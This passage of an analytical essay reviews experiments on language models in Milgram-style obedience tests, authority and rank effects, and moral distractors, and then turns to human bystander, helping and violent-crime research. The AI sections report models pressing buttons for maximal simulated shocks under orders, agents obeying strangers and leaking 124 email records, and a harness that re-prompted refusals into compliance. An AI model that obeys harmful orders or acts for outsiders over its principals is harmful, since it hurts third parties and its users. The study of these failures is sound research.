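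None of these explanations requires that the participants wanted power or that they wanted to hurt anyone before they arrived. The explanations differ on whether the participants had adopted one of the experimenter's goals or were unable to stop.

### An obedience experiment with eleven models

In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022), Gati Aher and colleagues ran an early version of Milgram's obedience experiment with a language model. They described the situation to the model and asked it, one shock at a time, what a participant would do. As in the original experiment, the simulated participants most often stopped at 300 volts, where the learner starts to refuse. Since the model's training data might have included descriptions of Milgram's experiment, they also invented a new scenario with the same structure. Their model predates most of the training that teaches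 current models to refuse harmful requests.

The most detailed experiment since then is reported in *Open-source LLMs administer maximum electric shocks in a Milgram-like obedience experiment* (Pihlakas and Dagohoy, 2026). The model plays a teacher, Alice, and a program with fixed lines plays both the experimenter and the learner, Bob. The teacher has 12 buttons instead of Milgram's 30 switches. Bob barely notices the first shocks, calls the seventh and eighth very painful, begs for the experiment to stop after the ninth and tenth, and does not respond after the eleventh. Each time Bob makes a mistake, the model must begin its reply with PRESSED or REFUSE, and may then add a comment. If it refuses, the experimenter insists, up to five times per run. After that, another refusal ends the run.

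Pihlakas and Dagohoy varied three things, which gave eight conditions:

- whether the model could see its own earlier comments, or only the words PRESSED and REFUSE;
- whether the fifth prod was Milgram's last one or a threat to shut the model down;
- whether the program pressed every other button in the model's name.

They tested 11 models with public parameters 30 times in each condition, for a total of 2,640 runs. According to their abstract, most models reached or approached the final shock before refusing. This is true of the highest button each model pressed in any of its 30 runs, but a single unusual run can raise that maximum. For example, MiniMax-M2.5 reached the twelfth button once in the condition closest to Milgram's, but its average there was below 1.

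The next table shows how many runs ended with the final shock in three of the conditions without automatic presses. The first column of numbers is for the condition closest to Milgram's, and the last column gives the average highest button pressed in that condition.

| Model | Comments kept | Comments removed | Comments kept, shutdown threat | Average highest button, comments kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
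| LFM2-24B | 28 | 29 | 26 | 11.9 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 20 | 20 | 16 | 10.8 |
| Gemma 3n | 15 | 30 | 14 | 10.4 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 1 | 7 | 4 | 9.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 8.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0 | 18 | 0 | 7.4 |
| Mistral Small | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5.3 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5.2 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.5 |
| All models, of 330 runs | 65 | 105 | 61 | |

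In the condition closest to Milgram's, three models often gave the final shock and the other eight almost never did. The overall rate was 20 percent, compared with 65 percent for Milgram's participants. Several of the eight still gave shocks that Bob called very painful. Kimi-K2.5 never gave the final shock in any of its 240 runs across the eight conditions.

Removing the model's comments had the most striking effect. DeepSeek-V3 gave the final shock in 18 of 30 runs, up from 0, and Gemma gave it in all 30, up from 15. DeepSeek-V3 first refused at about the eighth button on average with its comments and at about the tenth without them. Software that runs agents often shortens a model's history in this way to save money or space, and developers would not expect this to make the model more willing to harm someone.

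Pihlakas and Dagohoy suspect that models tend to continue whatever pattern is in their context, so that a history consisting only of the word PRESSED makes another PRESSED more likely. They have not tested this separately, but propose to do so by hiding the earlier presses as well. The comments may also have mattered because they could contain doubts about earlier shocks. Milgram's obedient participants skipped the announcement of the voltage more often than the disobedient ones, and Robbins suggests that they had stopped telling themselves what they were doing. In people, though, stress could have caused both the skipping and the obedience. With the models, the researchers removed the comments, so the removal must have caused the change.

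Automatic presses also raised the number of final shocks, from 65 to 101 of 330 runs when comments stayed in view. This is partly arithmetic, because the model then makes only six decisions instead of 12. If it presses each button with a probability of .9, it reaches the end in 28 percent of runs (.9¹²) when it decides every time and in 53 percent (.9⁶) when it decides every other time. The increase therefore does not establish that models became more likely to press because of what they had supposedly done before.

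The threat of shutdown made almost no difference to obedience overall. Omohundro argued that goal-seeking systems would tend to put their own survival first. If models generally did this, the threat should have made them obey more. But the test was weak, because the experimenter made the threat only after a model had refused several times, so the models that obeyed most readily often never received it.

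The gpt-oss results need some caution. In the condition closest to Milgram's, almost 40 percent of the replies from gpt-oss-20B did not follow the required format. The program discarded these replies and prompted the model again, up to ten times, until it got a usable one. Pihlakas and Dagohoy think most of the discarded replies were refusals but have not checked. If they are right, gpt-oss-20B refused more often than its 20 final shocks suggest, and the program turned some of its refusals into compliance. Agents that run on similar software could fail in the same way. The researchers also turned off content filters, did no significance tests, and tested no proprietary models.

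### Other experiments on authority

Ziv Ben-Zion, who studies language models and mental health at the University of Haifa, found a much higher rate of obedience. The source is an interview, CTech's *The AI agents knew it was immoral, and yet they did it*, so the study's design is known only in outline. Ben-Zion and his colleagues placed two versions of ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and the open model Kimi in a digital version of Milgram's experiment. In 79 percent of 80 runs, the model went to 450 volts. When the researchers asked afterward, the models rated the stronger shocks as less moral than the weaker ones.

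In the interview, this is described as 79 percent of the agents, but there were only four models, and 79 percent of 80 runs is 63. If each model had 20 runs, three models could have obeyed every time and the fourth only three times, in which case the average would not describe any of them. When a model refused because it was an AI system, the researchers told it to imagine that it was human. This removed one reason for refusing and may explain part of the difference from the 20 percent in Pihlakas and Dagohoy's closest condition. The two studies also used different models and instructions.

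Milgram's experimenter had authority because of his position. In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026) tested whether position alone affects models. They had two copies of a model play people of unequal rank, such as a principal and a teacher or a head chef and a sous chef. One copy asked the other for something that a model should refuse, and a third model judged whether the other copy complied. Across six models, compliance ranged from 7.4 to 11.5 percent when the superior asked and from 5.2 to 8.1 percent when the subordinate asked.

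The direction was the same in all six models, but the effect was small. For two groups of equal size, one can convert the difference between two rates into a correlation:

r = (p₁ − p₂) / [2√(p(1 − p))]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and p is their average. The largest difference, between 9.8 and 6.1 percent for GPT-4.1, gives about .07. Funder and Ozer put the situational effects in famous experiments such as Milgram's at about .35 to .45. The requests were also much milder on the whole, and one was for a dirty joke. The judge agreed with human raters only about 83 percent of the time. A second table in the paper also gives different rates for two of the models, including Qwen 2.5 7B, whose rate for superiors is 11.5 percent in one table and 7.3 percent in the other.

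Vijjini and colleagues also added one sentence telling the models not to let rank influence them. This changed GPT-5's behavior far more than the rank of the person asking did, reducing its compliance to 0.3 percent or less regardless of who asked. Llama 3.1 8B's compliance fell only to between 5 and 7 percent.

The power to punish can have a large effect on whether models cooperate. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026), models played a public goods game, in which players can pay into a shared pot that benefits everyone, but each player does better by letting the others pay. Grok cooperated 16 percent of the time on its own and 100 percent of the time once a manager could punish it. Obedience benefited the group in this game, but whether it does harm depends on what the person in charge wants.

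Some language-model agents obey people who have no authority over them. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes tests in which strangers made requests of agents that belonged to someone else. The agents complied with most of these requests, in one case disclosing 124 email records. They refused only requests that looked openly suspicious, such as handing over their own configuration files. When Milgram varied who was in charge, by contrast, most people stopped obeying once the experimenter was out of the room.

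### People and runs

Most people had never heard of an obedience experiment when Milgram recruited his volunteers. A language model's training data probably includes descriptions of his experiment, and two of the phrases that Pihlakas and Dagohoy gave their experimenter closely follow Milgram's wording. It is unclear how recognizing the experiment would affect a model's behavior. The model might refuse because most writing about Milgram treats obedience as a moral failure, or it might continue because the teacher usually does in the familiar story or because the shocks in it are fake. A new scenario like the one Aher and colleagues invented makes recognition less likely, but a model could still identify it as a test.

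A model may also treat the experiment as fiction, in which it plays Alice and hurts nobody by having her press the last button. Milgram's defenders answered a similar objection by citing participants' visible distress and what they later said they had believed. Both kinds of evidence are weaker for models. Expressions of distress could belong to the character as much as the button presses do, and Pihlakas and Dagohoy have not counted how often they occur. Ben-Zion's models rated 450 volts as worse than 15, which shows that they could rank the acts but not that they believed the shocks were real. Experiments with tools that appear to have real effects give better evidence about what an agent will do.

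Running one model 30 times also differs from testing 30 people. Milgram tested 40 people once each. His 65 percent obedience rate could mean that 26 of them would obey every time and 14 never would, that each had a 65 percent chance of obeying on a given day, or something in between. He couldn't repeat the session to find out, because afterward the participants knew the shocks were fake. Pihlakas and Dagohoy can say quite precisely how often LFM2-24B gives the final shock, but they tested only 11 models, chosen because a particular company offered access to them. Their 20 percent is an average over those models and would change with a different selection.

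On the other hand, repeated runs allow a calculation that Milgram's data do not. If pᵢ is the rate at which model i gives the final shock and p is the average rate, the share of the variance that lies between models is

Var(pᵢ) / [p(1 − p)]

In the condition closest to Milgram's, this comes to .104/.158, or about .66. This is also the expected correlation between two runs of the same model, so temporal stability was fairly high. Most models behaved predictably, and only Gemma was close to even odds of obeying.

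The models' ranking also stayed largely the same when the condition changed. The correlation between the first two columns of the table, with and without comments, is .84, and between the first and third, with and without the threat, it is .99. Both are much higher than Mischel and Peake's .13 for different kinds of conscientious behavior, but the situations here are far more alike, since each is the same experiment with one detail changed. A few very obedient models also account for much of the correlation. A fairer comparison would test the same models in experiments that share only the conflict between orders and harm.

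### Harm without a wish for power

When Milgram let people choose the voltage themselves, only one of 40 went to the maximum. Few people, therefore, wanted to give strong shocks. Those who obeyed orders to continue gained no money or influence, and would have lost nothing by stopping at 150 volts. They believed they were doing serious harm, but the harm served no lasting aim of theirs. At most, they may have wanted to be helpful for an hour.

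Obedience doesn't affect the argument from instability about a model's own pursuit of power, but it is another way that context-dependent behavior can become dangerous. If a model without a lasting goal follows orders, the person giving them can supply the goal. A thousand obedient copies of a model will work toward the same goal as long as the same person instructs them. Similarly, an official who wants to stay in power needs people who carry out orders, even if those people don't want power themselves.

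Harm done out of obedience to an authority depends on the authority's continued attention, and it tends to end when the authority loses interest or when others refuse. Most of Milgram's participants stopped when the experimenter gave his orders by telephone, and some of those who continued secretly gave weaker shocks than he had told them to. Agents that comply with strangers are dangerous in a less organized way, because different strangers want different things.

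Pihlakas and Dagohoy go further and suggest that having fewer goals might make a model less safe, because a model that thinks less about where its actions lead may be more willing to press the next button. Their experiment did not measure how goal-directed the models were, so this remains a guess. It does fit the finding that Kimi-K2.5 refused the last shock in every condition, while DeepSeek-V3 refused it in one condition and usually gave it in another. An evaluator who had tested DeepSeek-V3 only with its comments in view would have seen 30 runs without a final shock and might have approved it for a system that deletes those comments.

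## Experiments on helping and on irrelevant influences

Milgram's participants obeyed orders to hurt someone. Experiments on helping involve no such orders and test whether people will take a few minutes to prevent harm. Some of the circumstances that seemed to affect whether people helped were so minor that philosophers took them as evidence against the existence of virtues. More recent experiments test whether equally minor additions to a prompt change language models' moral choices.

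### Seminary students in a hurry

In *From Jerusalem to Jericho*, Darley and Batson (1973) based their experiment on the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a priest and a Levite pass a wounded man on the road and a Samaritan stops. Forty students at Princeton Theological Seminary filled in questionnaires about their religion and later came in one at a time to prepare a short talk, either on the parable or on jobs for seminary graduates. An assistant then sent each student to another building to record the talk, telling some that they were late, some that they should go right over, and some that they had a few minutes to spare. In an alley on the way, a man sat slumped in a doorway with his eyes closed. He coughed twice and groaned as the student went by.

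Five of the 8 students with time to spare (63 percent) offered some help, compared with 10 of the 22 who were to go right over (45 percent) and 1 of the 10 who were late (10 percent). Hurry had a statistically significant effect, but with groups this small, the true effect could be much larger or smaller.

The experiment did not establish another claim it is famous for, that thinking about the parable of the Good Samaritan does not increase helping. Among students on their way to talk about the parable, 10 of 19 helped (53 percent), compared with 6 of the 21 others (29 percent). Darley and Batson drew their conclusion because this difference was not significant, but the data are compatible with anything from a slight decrease in helping to an increase of about 50 percentage points. The correlation with helping was .25 for the topic of the talk and −.37 for hurry, so the two influences may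 not have differed much in strength. Anthony Greenwald objected in 1975 that the data did not support a conclusion of no effect.

The questionnaires did not predict who would stop, but they measured why the students were religious rather than how kind they were, so they are a poor test of compassion as a trait. Among the 16 who helped, those with more orthodox beliefs were more likely to insist on helping after the man said he was all right (r = .63). Some helpers left only after he had asked them several times. Darley and Batson found this pattern only after looking at the data, and in very few people.

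### Other bystanders

John Darley and Bibb Latané (1968) had earlier run an experiment in response to the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York. Newspapers said 38 people had watched the murder without helping, an account historians have since questioned. In the experiment, a student sat alone in a small room and talked with others over an intercom about life at college. The other voices were recordings. One recorded speaker mentioned that he was prone to seizures and later seemed to have one. Only one microphone worked at a time, so the student could not find out whether anybody else had gone for help.

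In Darley and Latané's experiment, 85 percent of students who thought that they alone could hear the victim went for help before the seizure ended. This fell to 62 percent when students thought one other person was listening and 31 percent when they thought four others were. Darley and Latané attributed the drop to diffusion of responsibility, in which each person feels less obliged to act when others could. Many of the students who stayed in their rooms were visibly upset, so they were not simply indifferent.

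These are rates for individuals, whereas a victim needs only one person to act. If n bystanders decide independently and each helps with probability p, the probability that at least one of them helps is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Bystanders who can hear the victim | Chance that each one helps | Chance that at least one helps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 85% |
| 2 | 62% | 86% |
| 5 | 31% | 84% |

If each person decided independently whether to help, the victim would have been equally safe in all three conditions. Independence is plausible when people sit in separate rooms, but less so when they can see one another, because each may take the others' inaction as a sign that nothing is wrong.

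Philpot, Liebst and colleagues, in *Would I be Helped?* (2020), used street camera footage from the centers of Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, England, to measure how often somebody helps in real conflicts. From 1,225 clips they selected 219 arguments and fights that were clear enough to code, ranging from animated disagreements to serious violence. At least one bystander intervened in 90.9 percent of them, for example by making a calming gesture, standing between the opponents or pulling one of them away. On average, 3.76 people intervened out of about 16 present. Rates did not differ significantly between the three cities.

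Each additional bystander multiplied the odds that someone would intervene by about 1.1. If the chance of intervention were 80 percent (odds of 4 to 1) with five bystanders, it would be about 91 percent (10 to 1) with fifteen. The study did not test whether each person becomes less likely to act in a crowd, because it did not compare people in groups with people alone. On average, just under a quarter of those present intervened, so diffusion of responsibility could still have been substantial.

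The figure of nine in ten may be high for two reasons. Philpot and colleagues counted everybody except the two original opponents as a bystander, including any friends who had come with them, who would have more reason to step in than strangers. They also counted a single open-handed gesture as an intervention. On the other hand, the footage had no sound, so they missed people who only shouted at the opponents to stop. Earlier studies that relied on case files or on observers in bars reported rates between 11 and 74 percent.

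### A coin in a telephone booth

Alice Isen and Paula Levin (1972) tested an influence that, unlike hurry or the presence of others, has no bearing on whether a person should stop to help. They left a dime in the coin return of some public telephones and waited until a caller came out. A woman then dropped a folder of papers in the caller's path. Of the 16 people who had found a dime, 14 helped her pick up the papers, compared with one of the 25 who had not.

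As a correlation, this is about .85, or four times the average for experiments in social psychology. An effect so large should be easy to find again, but neither Gregory Blevins and Terrance Murphy in 1974 nor James Weyant and Russell Clark in 1977, with a larger sample, found it. Levin and Isen had some success in 1975 with a variation in which callers found a stamped letter that somebody had forgotten to mail. Other studies support the broader claim that people in a good mood are more helpful, but the original result, in which ten cents turned almost everyone from unhelpful to helpful, has not been replicated.

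The effect of other bystanders has held up much better. Peter Fischer and colleagues (2011) combined studies with more than 7,700 participants and found that individuals help less when others are present, though the effect was smaller in dangerous emergencies. There is less evidence that hurry reduces helping. In a related 1978 experiment by Batson and colleagues, hurry reduced helping mainly among participants who believed the experimenter badly needed their results.

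### The dispute about virtue

Philosophers took up these experiments because many ethical theories since Aristotle's treat virtues such as compassion and courage as central. Gilbert Harman argued in 1999 that people who explain conduct by character habitually overlook the situation, and that psychologists have found no good evidence for ordinary character traits. John Doris developed the case in three steps in *Lack of Character* (2002).

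1. If broad virtues governed most people's behavior, people would act compassionately in most of the situations that call for compassion.
2. Experiments show that they do not.
3. Therefore broad virtues do not govern most people's behavior.

Doris accepts that people have lasting local traits, such as a tendency to be compassionate with friends when there is no rush. These traits resemble the if–then profiles that Mischel and Shoda described. He concludes that a person who wants to behave well should pay more attention to which situations she enters and rely less on her character once she is in them. A recovering alcoholic, for example, does better to avoid bars than to count on his willpower inside one.

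The argument is persuasive mainly because the influences are so slight. Being a few minutes late to record a talk is hardly a good reason for a compassionate person not to help a man who may be seriously ill. If so little can stop someone from helping, calling them compassionate overstates how reliably they will help. Doris emphasized the dime experiment for the same reason, and the failed replications deprive him of his most striking example. His case does not depend on it, since he also drew on the other helping experiments and on the studies of children's honesty.

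Some critics reply that virtue is rare. Micah Lott (2014) compares it to a skill that takes long practice, which would explain why most students in an experiment lack it. This reply is logically sound, because a low average cannot rule out a reliable minority. One of the ten late students did stop, but nobody knows whether he would have stopped in other situations. These critics also concede much of what Doris wanted to show, because a virtue that hardly anyone has cannot explain much of what people ordinarily do.

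Other critics say that participants may not have seen the situation as the experimenter did. Gopal Sreenivasan (2002) argues that before calling someone inconsistent, a researcher should check that the person thought the situations called for the same response. The interviews at Princeton partly support him. Almost all the late students recalled, on reflection, that the man might have needed help, but many had apparently not realized this as they passed him. Others looked anxious when they arrived and seemed to have decided not to stop. Darley and Batson point out that these students were also helping the experimenter, who was waiting for them, and that this conflict explains their failure to stop better than callousness does. The 1978 experiment fits this interpretation.

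A situationist can answer that noticing distress is part of compassion. A doctor who overlooks symptoms whenever she is behind schedule is not reliable, even if she treats the symptoms she sees well. This is a good answer for the students who failed to notice, but a weaker one for those who noticed and were torn, since keeping a promise to one person can be a real reason not to stop for another.

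A further objection is Epstein's, that single acts are poor tests of a trait. Each student met the man in the doorway only once, so this experiment, like Milgram's, did not measure consistency. Suppose that the students differ in compassion in a fixed order, and that being late simply raises the amount of compassion it takes to stop. Everyone in the 10 percent who stop when late would then also belong to the 63 percent who stop with time to spare. If p₁ and p₂ are the rates of stopping in the two conditions and p₁₂ is the share who would stop in both, the correlation between the two acts is

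r = (p₁₂ − p₁p₂) / √[p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂)]

With p₁ = .63, p₂ = .10 and p₁₂ = .10, this gives .037/.145, or about .26. A yes-or-no measure would therefore produce a correlation in the range that Mischel found disappointing even if every student kept the same place in the order. The results are equally compatible with students who stop at random and have no stable order.

Doris could accept this calculation. Virtue, as he understands it, requires people to act well in each situation, and the students who ignored the man in the doorway failed to do so even though they kept their rank. The experiments are good evidence that many ordinary people are not reliably helpful, but weak evidence against lasting differences between people. They also give little support to the idea that people whose behavior changes with the situation lack goals, because the late students walked past a man in need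 to do something they had agreed to do.

### Relevant and irrelevant features

A change in judgment is a fault only if its cause should have made no difference. Whether the man in the doorway is ill or asleep should affect what a passer-by does, and the smell from a nearby bakery should not. Let r stand for the morally relevant features of a case, u for everything else about it, and J(r, u) for the judgment. A good judge meets two conditions:

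- J(r, u) = J(r, u′), so that changing only the irrelevant features leaves the judgment alone;
- J(r, u) ≠ J(r′, u) whenever r and r′ call for different verdicts.

A model that answered "A" to every question would meet the first condition perfectly but would be useless as a judge. A model's consistency across prompts, whether high or low, therefore doesn't prove that its judgment is good or bad until a researcher has said which features should affect its answers.

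*Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* concerns the first condition. The researchers collected 60 short texts and images, with ten pleasant, ten neutral and ten unpleasant items in each medium. One pleasant text describes a quiet Saturday breakfast, and an unpleasant one describes a drunk man who smells of urine and grabs the reader's sleeve at a train station. The researchers removed material that might excuse someone from a duty, such as a death in the family. They then placed each text before a moral question and joined the two with the word "Later".

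Most of the questions came from a collection called MoralChoice and offered two actions. In 687 clear-cut cases, one action is plainly better, such as helping the victim of a hit-and-run accident instead of ignoring him. In 680 hard cases, both actions break some moral rule. The researchers read off the probabilities that the model assigned to the two answers and calculated

p(follows the rule) / [p(follows the rule) + p(breaks the rule)]

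If a model gives a probability of .60 to the answer that follows the rule, .20 to the one that breaks it and .20 to irrelevant text, the measure is .60/.80, or 75 percent. The researchers asked every question with the answers in both orders and averaged the results, so that a preference for option A would cancel out.

The table gives the averages for the clear-cut cases.

| Model | No added text | Pleasant text | Neutral text | Unpleasant text |
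|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 97.6% | 98.1% | 97.9% | 95.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 96.2% | 74.7% | 75.7% | 66.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | 98.0% | 99.1% | 98.8% | 86.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.6% | 98.8% |

The paper's headline result is a shift of over 30 percent in Llama 3.2, a model with 3 billion parameters, after unpleasant texts. Based on the averages in the table, the measure fell by 29.7 points. But neutral texts also lowered it by about 20 points, and a text about a pleasant breakfast had nearly the same effect as a neutral scene. Most of the change in Llama therefore comes from having any extra text before the question, and only about 9 points come from the unpleasantness. Qwen3 gives better evidence that tone has an effect, because neutral texts left its answers almost unchanged while unpleasant ones lowered the measure by 12 points.

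In the clear-cut cases, the answers of GPT-4.1, the only large model in the study, shifted by about one percentage point. In the hard cases, unpleasant texts did not change its answers significantly compared with no text. One point still matters if the wrong choice is rare and dangerous. The probability of the rule-breaking answer rose about sevenfold, from 0.18 to 1.25 percent, and a company that ran millions of such decisions would notice the difference. OpenAI has since released much stronger models, and the study does not show how they would respond.

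The researchers also had the models judge other people's conduct, and the results were less consistent. Unpleasant texts raised the probability that Qwen3 would call an everyday action wrong from 12 to 33 percent. But when the same model judged 250 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum, added text of any tone, including unpleasant text, made it more lenient toward the person who wrote the post. The probability it gave to the verdict that the writer was not at fault rose from 47 percent without added text to between 73 and 79 percent with it.

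Images had much smaller effects. In tests on two small models, an unpleasant picture, such as one of garbage, lowered the measure by about one point at most.

Explicit reasoning reduced the effect of unpleasant texts on Qwen3. On a set of 50 clear-cut cases, the texts lowered its result by 7.4 points when it answered at once and by 1.2 points when it reasoned first. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant circumstances reduced the effect of unpleasant texts on Qwen3 from 12 points to 2, but slightly increased the effects on Gemma and Llama.

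Qwen3's written reasoning suggests why the added texts mattered. In one case, it included the possibility that the user might be in a bad mood after an experience with a messy roommate, and then turned to what such a person would likely do. The added texts are in the second person, and the question that follows is about what "you" would do, so a model can reasonably treat the whole prompt as a story about one character and predict that character's next action. The bad mood is then relevant evidence. Sreenivasan raised the same difficulty about human participants, who may have been answering a different question from the one the experimenter had in mind.

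The researchers offer a related explanation based on Lott's view that virtue is rare. If people in the training data seldom behave well after a bad experience, a model that has learned to produce probable text will predict that they behave badly. Training a model to give likely answers would then work against training it to give good ones.

### Changes that should matter

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, examined changes that do bear on the moral question. They rewrote 302 of the hard cases from MoralChoice in up to three ways each. One version spelled out the good that breaking the rule would do, another described the victims' suffering vividly, and a third replaced strangers with people close to the decision maker. In one case, a gang is holding hostages, and killing its leader is the only way to save them. In the close-relationship version,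 the hostages are "your family".

For each change, the researchers calculated how much the probability of breaking the rule went up:

shift = p(breaks the rule | changed case) − p(breaks the rule | original case)

They asked each question in three formats, with the answer options in both orders, ten times each, and averaged the 60 responses. Nearly all of the 22 models moved toward breaking the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. The size of the shift did not depend on how strict a model was at the start, so a model that nearly always follows rules in the original cases can still shift when the context changes. Newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic shifted less than their older ones, while newer open models such as Llama and DeepSeek shifted more than older open models.

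Sauter and Schirmer did not include irrelevant changes for comparison, so some of the shift could be due to rewording alone. The distractor experiment allows a rough check because it used the same collection of hard cases. Its neutral texts moved the four models by 1 to 4 points, three of them toward following the rule. Sauter and Schirmer's shifts of 5 to 15 points away from following the rule are therefore probably mostly responses to the content, although the two studies tested mostly different models and added different amounts of text.

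It is harder to say whether the models shifted by the right amount. The 132 people surveyed on 20 of the cases also became more willing to break the rule. Close relationships affected them most (12 points) and good consequences least (8 points), whereas most models responded most strongly to consequences. A model whose answers resembled people's in the original cases did not necessarily respond to the changes as people did. But human responses are not a standard of correctness. Some moral philosophers hold that a stranger's life counts as much as a brother's, and on that view the "your family" version changes nothing relevant. A language model has no family, so when it gives weight to family it must be answering on behalf of somebody else.

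In one model, Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers could increase or reduce this sensitivity by adding or subtracting the average difference in internal activity between original and changed cases. This lowered scores on tests of general ability by 1 to 3 points. A developer could use this method to make a model for legal work follow rules more closely, but would still have to decide which kinds of sensitivity to keep.

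Relevant changes are also hard to separate from irrelevant ones in studies that count contradictions. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, asked three open models, including GPT-OSS-20B, to reason as a follower of one ethical theory, such as utilitarianism. They posed three versions of the question for each scenario, translated the answers into formal logic, and checked each pair of answers for contradictions. Contradiction rates ranged from negligible to 78 percent, depending on the scenario and the theory.

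The versions differed in framing and raised slightly different moral tensions, so a careful person might also answer some of them differently. Contradictory answers are therefore a less clear fault here than they would be if the questions were identical. Nokhiz and colleagues did the translation into logic with another language model and human annotators, and this step could also turn a difference in emphasis into a contradiction. The 78 percent figure is a maximum, so it is weak evidence of how often models contradict themselves in general.

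Only changes caused by irrelevant features give the argument from instability much support, because even an agent with a fixed goal will choose differently when the consequences change. If a description of breakfast changes the choice, a fixed goal is a less likely explanation. However, the late students in Princeton show that a minor circumstance can also determine which of several goals a person acts on. In the distractor study, irrelevant text had the largest effect on a model with 3 billion parameters and almost none on GPT-4.1. One large model cannot establish a trend, but nothing in these results suggests that the most capable models are the ones without stable aims.

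### Stated choices and acts

The models in these experiments responded to imaginary dilemmas, so they did not help or neglect anyone. In the main distractor experiment, they had to answer with a single letter, and nothing happened as a result. In the Princeton alley, the researchers recorded what the students did, and a student who stopped would be even later for his appointment. A model loses nothing by choosing to help the victim of a hit-and-run. Han and colleagues found that what models say about themselves is a poor guide to what they do. A model's choice in an imaginary dilemma may be no better a guide.

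Offering only two options also excludes much of what an agent could do. Sauter and Schirmer note that a real decision might involve asking for more information or finding a compromise, and that someone first has to notice the moral problem. MoralChoice states the problem outright, so a model can't overlook it as many of the late students seem to have done. A test closer to the alley experiment would give an agent an urgent task that requires opening files containing signs that someone else is about to be harmed. Researchers could vary the deadline and record whether the agent stops to report what it found.

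## Records of serious violence by people

Court files, police reports and histories of massacres concern people who injured or killed others, whereas the learner in Milgram's laboratory received no shocks and the man in the Princeton alley was acting. These records also cover years instead of minutes, so researchers can use them to examine whether the same people kept doing harm and how much the violence depended on where they were or whom they worked for.

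### Persistent offenders

Sweden gives every resident a personal number, which lets researchers link its national registers. In *The 1 % of the population accountable for 63 % of all violent crime convictions*, Falk, Wallinius and colleagues (2013) used these registers to study nearly 2.4 million people born in Sweden between 1958 and 1980. They counted each person's convictions from 1973 to 2004 for assault, robbery, homicide, threats, arson and similar crimes, but left out sexual offenses. Only 3.9 percent of the people studied had any such conviction.

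| Violent convictions per person | People | Share of population | Share of all violent convictions | Average number of other convictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 69,300 | 2.9% | 36.8% | 5.2 |
| 3–10 | 21,530 | 0.9% | 43.4% | 18.2 |
| 11 or more | 2,812 | 0.1% | 19.8% | 50.7 |

The last two rows together make up 1 percent of the population and 63.2 percent of the convictions. A group chosen for having many convictions is bound to have more than its share, so the figure needs a comparison with chance. If the 234,383 convictions had fallen on people at random, the average would still have been λ = 0.098 per person, and the probability of having exactly k would have been

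P(k) = λᵏe^−λ / k!

By this formula, about 350 people would have had three or more violent convictions. The actual number was 24,342, about 70 times as many, so people clearly differed in how likely they were to be convicted of violence.

The risk of another violent conviction also rose with each one. Of those with one conviction, 44 percent got a second. Of those with two, 59 percent got a third, and of those with three, 68 percent got a fourth. The risk may rise because violence becomes a habit or because a criminal record closes off other ways of life. But the rate would also rise if people differed in risk from the start and nobody changed. Suppose that half of first offenders have a 20 percent chance of another conviction each time, and the other half have an 80 percent chance. The overall rate is 50 percent after the first conviction, 68 percent after the second and 76 percent after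 the third, because fewer of the low-risk people are convicted again each time.

Persistent violent offenders also committed other kinds of crime. Those with 11 or more violent convictions averaged about 51 convictions for other crimes, and 93 percent had at least one for theft. A comparison group matched by sex and age, with no violent convictions, averaged 0.6 convictions for other crimes. At this extreme and over many years, different kinds of lawbreaking went together, whereas honesty in one classroom test barely predicted honesty in another.

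An older American study, described in Weisburd's *The Law of Crime Concentration and the Criminology of Place* (2015), found a similar concentration. Among almost 10,000 boys in Philadelphia, the 6 percent who were chronic offenders committed 51.9 percent of the offenses.

Convictions are an imperfect record of violence. Many assaults never reach a court, and the police may watch people they already know more closely, which would make violence look more concentrated among a few people than it is. But some people with one or two convictions may have stopped there only because they were in prison. Persistent offenders also had a slightly smaller share of the gravest crimes. People with only one or two violent convictions accounted for about 40 percent of the total for murder, manslaughter, aggravated assault and aggravated robbery.

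### How seldom violent people are violent

Even the Swedes with 11 or more violent convictions averaged only 16.5 each over nine to 31 years, or fewer than two a year. In *Violence* (2008), the sociologist Randall Collins argues that looking for violent individuals who are the same in every situation is a false lead, because even the toughest criminals are not violent most of the time. Serial killers, the most persistent of all, typically kill between six and 13 people over several years and go months between victims. Collins wants researchers to study violent situations instead, using video recordings, photographs and eyewitness accounts.

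Collins thinks violence is rare because it is difficult. In *Micro and Macro Causes of Violence* (2009), he writes that people in a confrontation feel a tension that can rise to paralyzing fear. Most bluster and then back down, and those who do strike or shoot often miss. Violence succeeds when attackers find a way around this barrier. They may find an isolated or frightened victim, perform for a cheering audience, or kill from a distance without facing anybody. Others hide their intentions until the last moment, as a hired killer does, or concentrate on technique, like a sniper calculating the wind.

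Some of the worst beatings and massacres begin when tension suddenly breaks, for example when police officers catch a driver after a high-speed chase, or when one side in a battle turns and runs. The attackers rush at a victim who can no longer resist and keep going long after they have won, which Collins calls "forward panic". The Strategy Bridge's *Reviewing Violence* describes the moment when one party turns away as the most dangerous.

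Collins estimates that only 1 to 7 percent of drunken episodes lead to violence. He and his students also recorded 89 confrontations they had witnessed. Fights lasted longer when onlookers cheered and died down when they were uninterested or opposed. This suggests that onlookers influence fights, but the observers did not choose the confrontations at random, and a crowd may cheer because a fight is already under way. Filmed violence is also mostly public, so it is a poor guide to what happens at home. Kilby (2008), reviewing Collins's book in *Shedding light on the dark zone*, nonetheless finds compelling its argument that violence is difficult and therefore rare.

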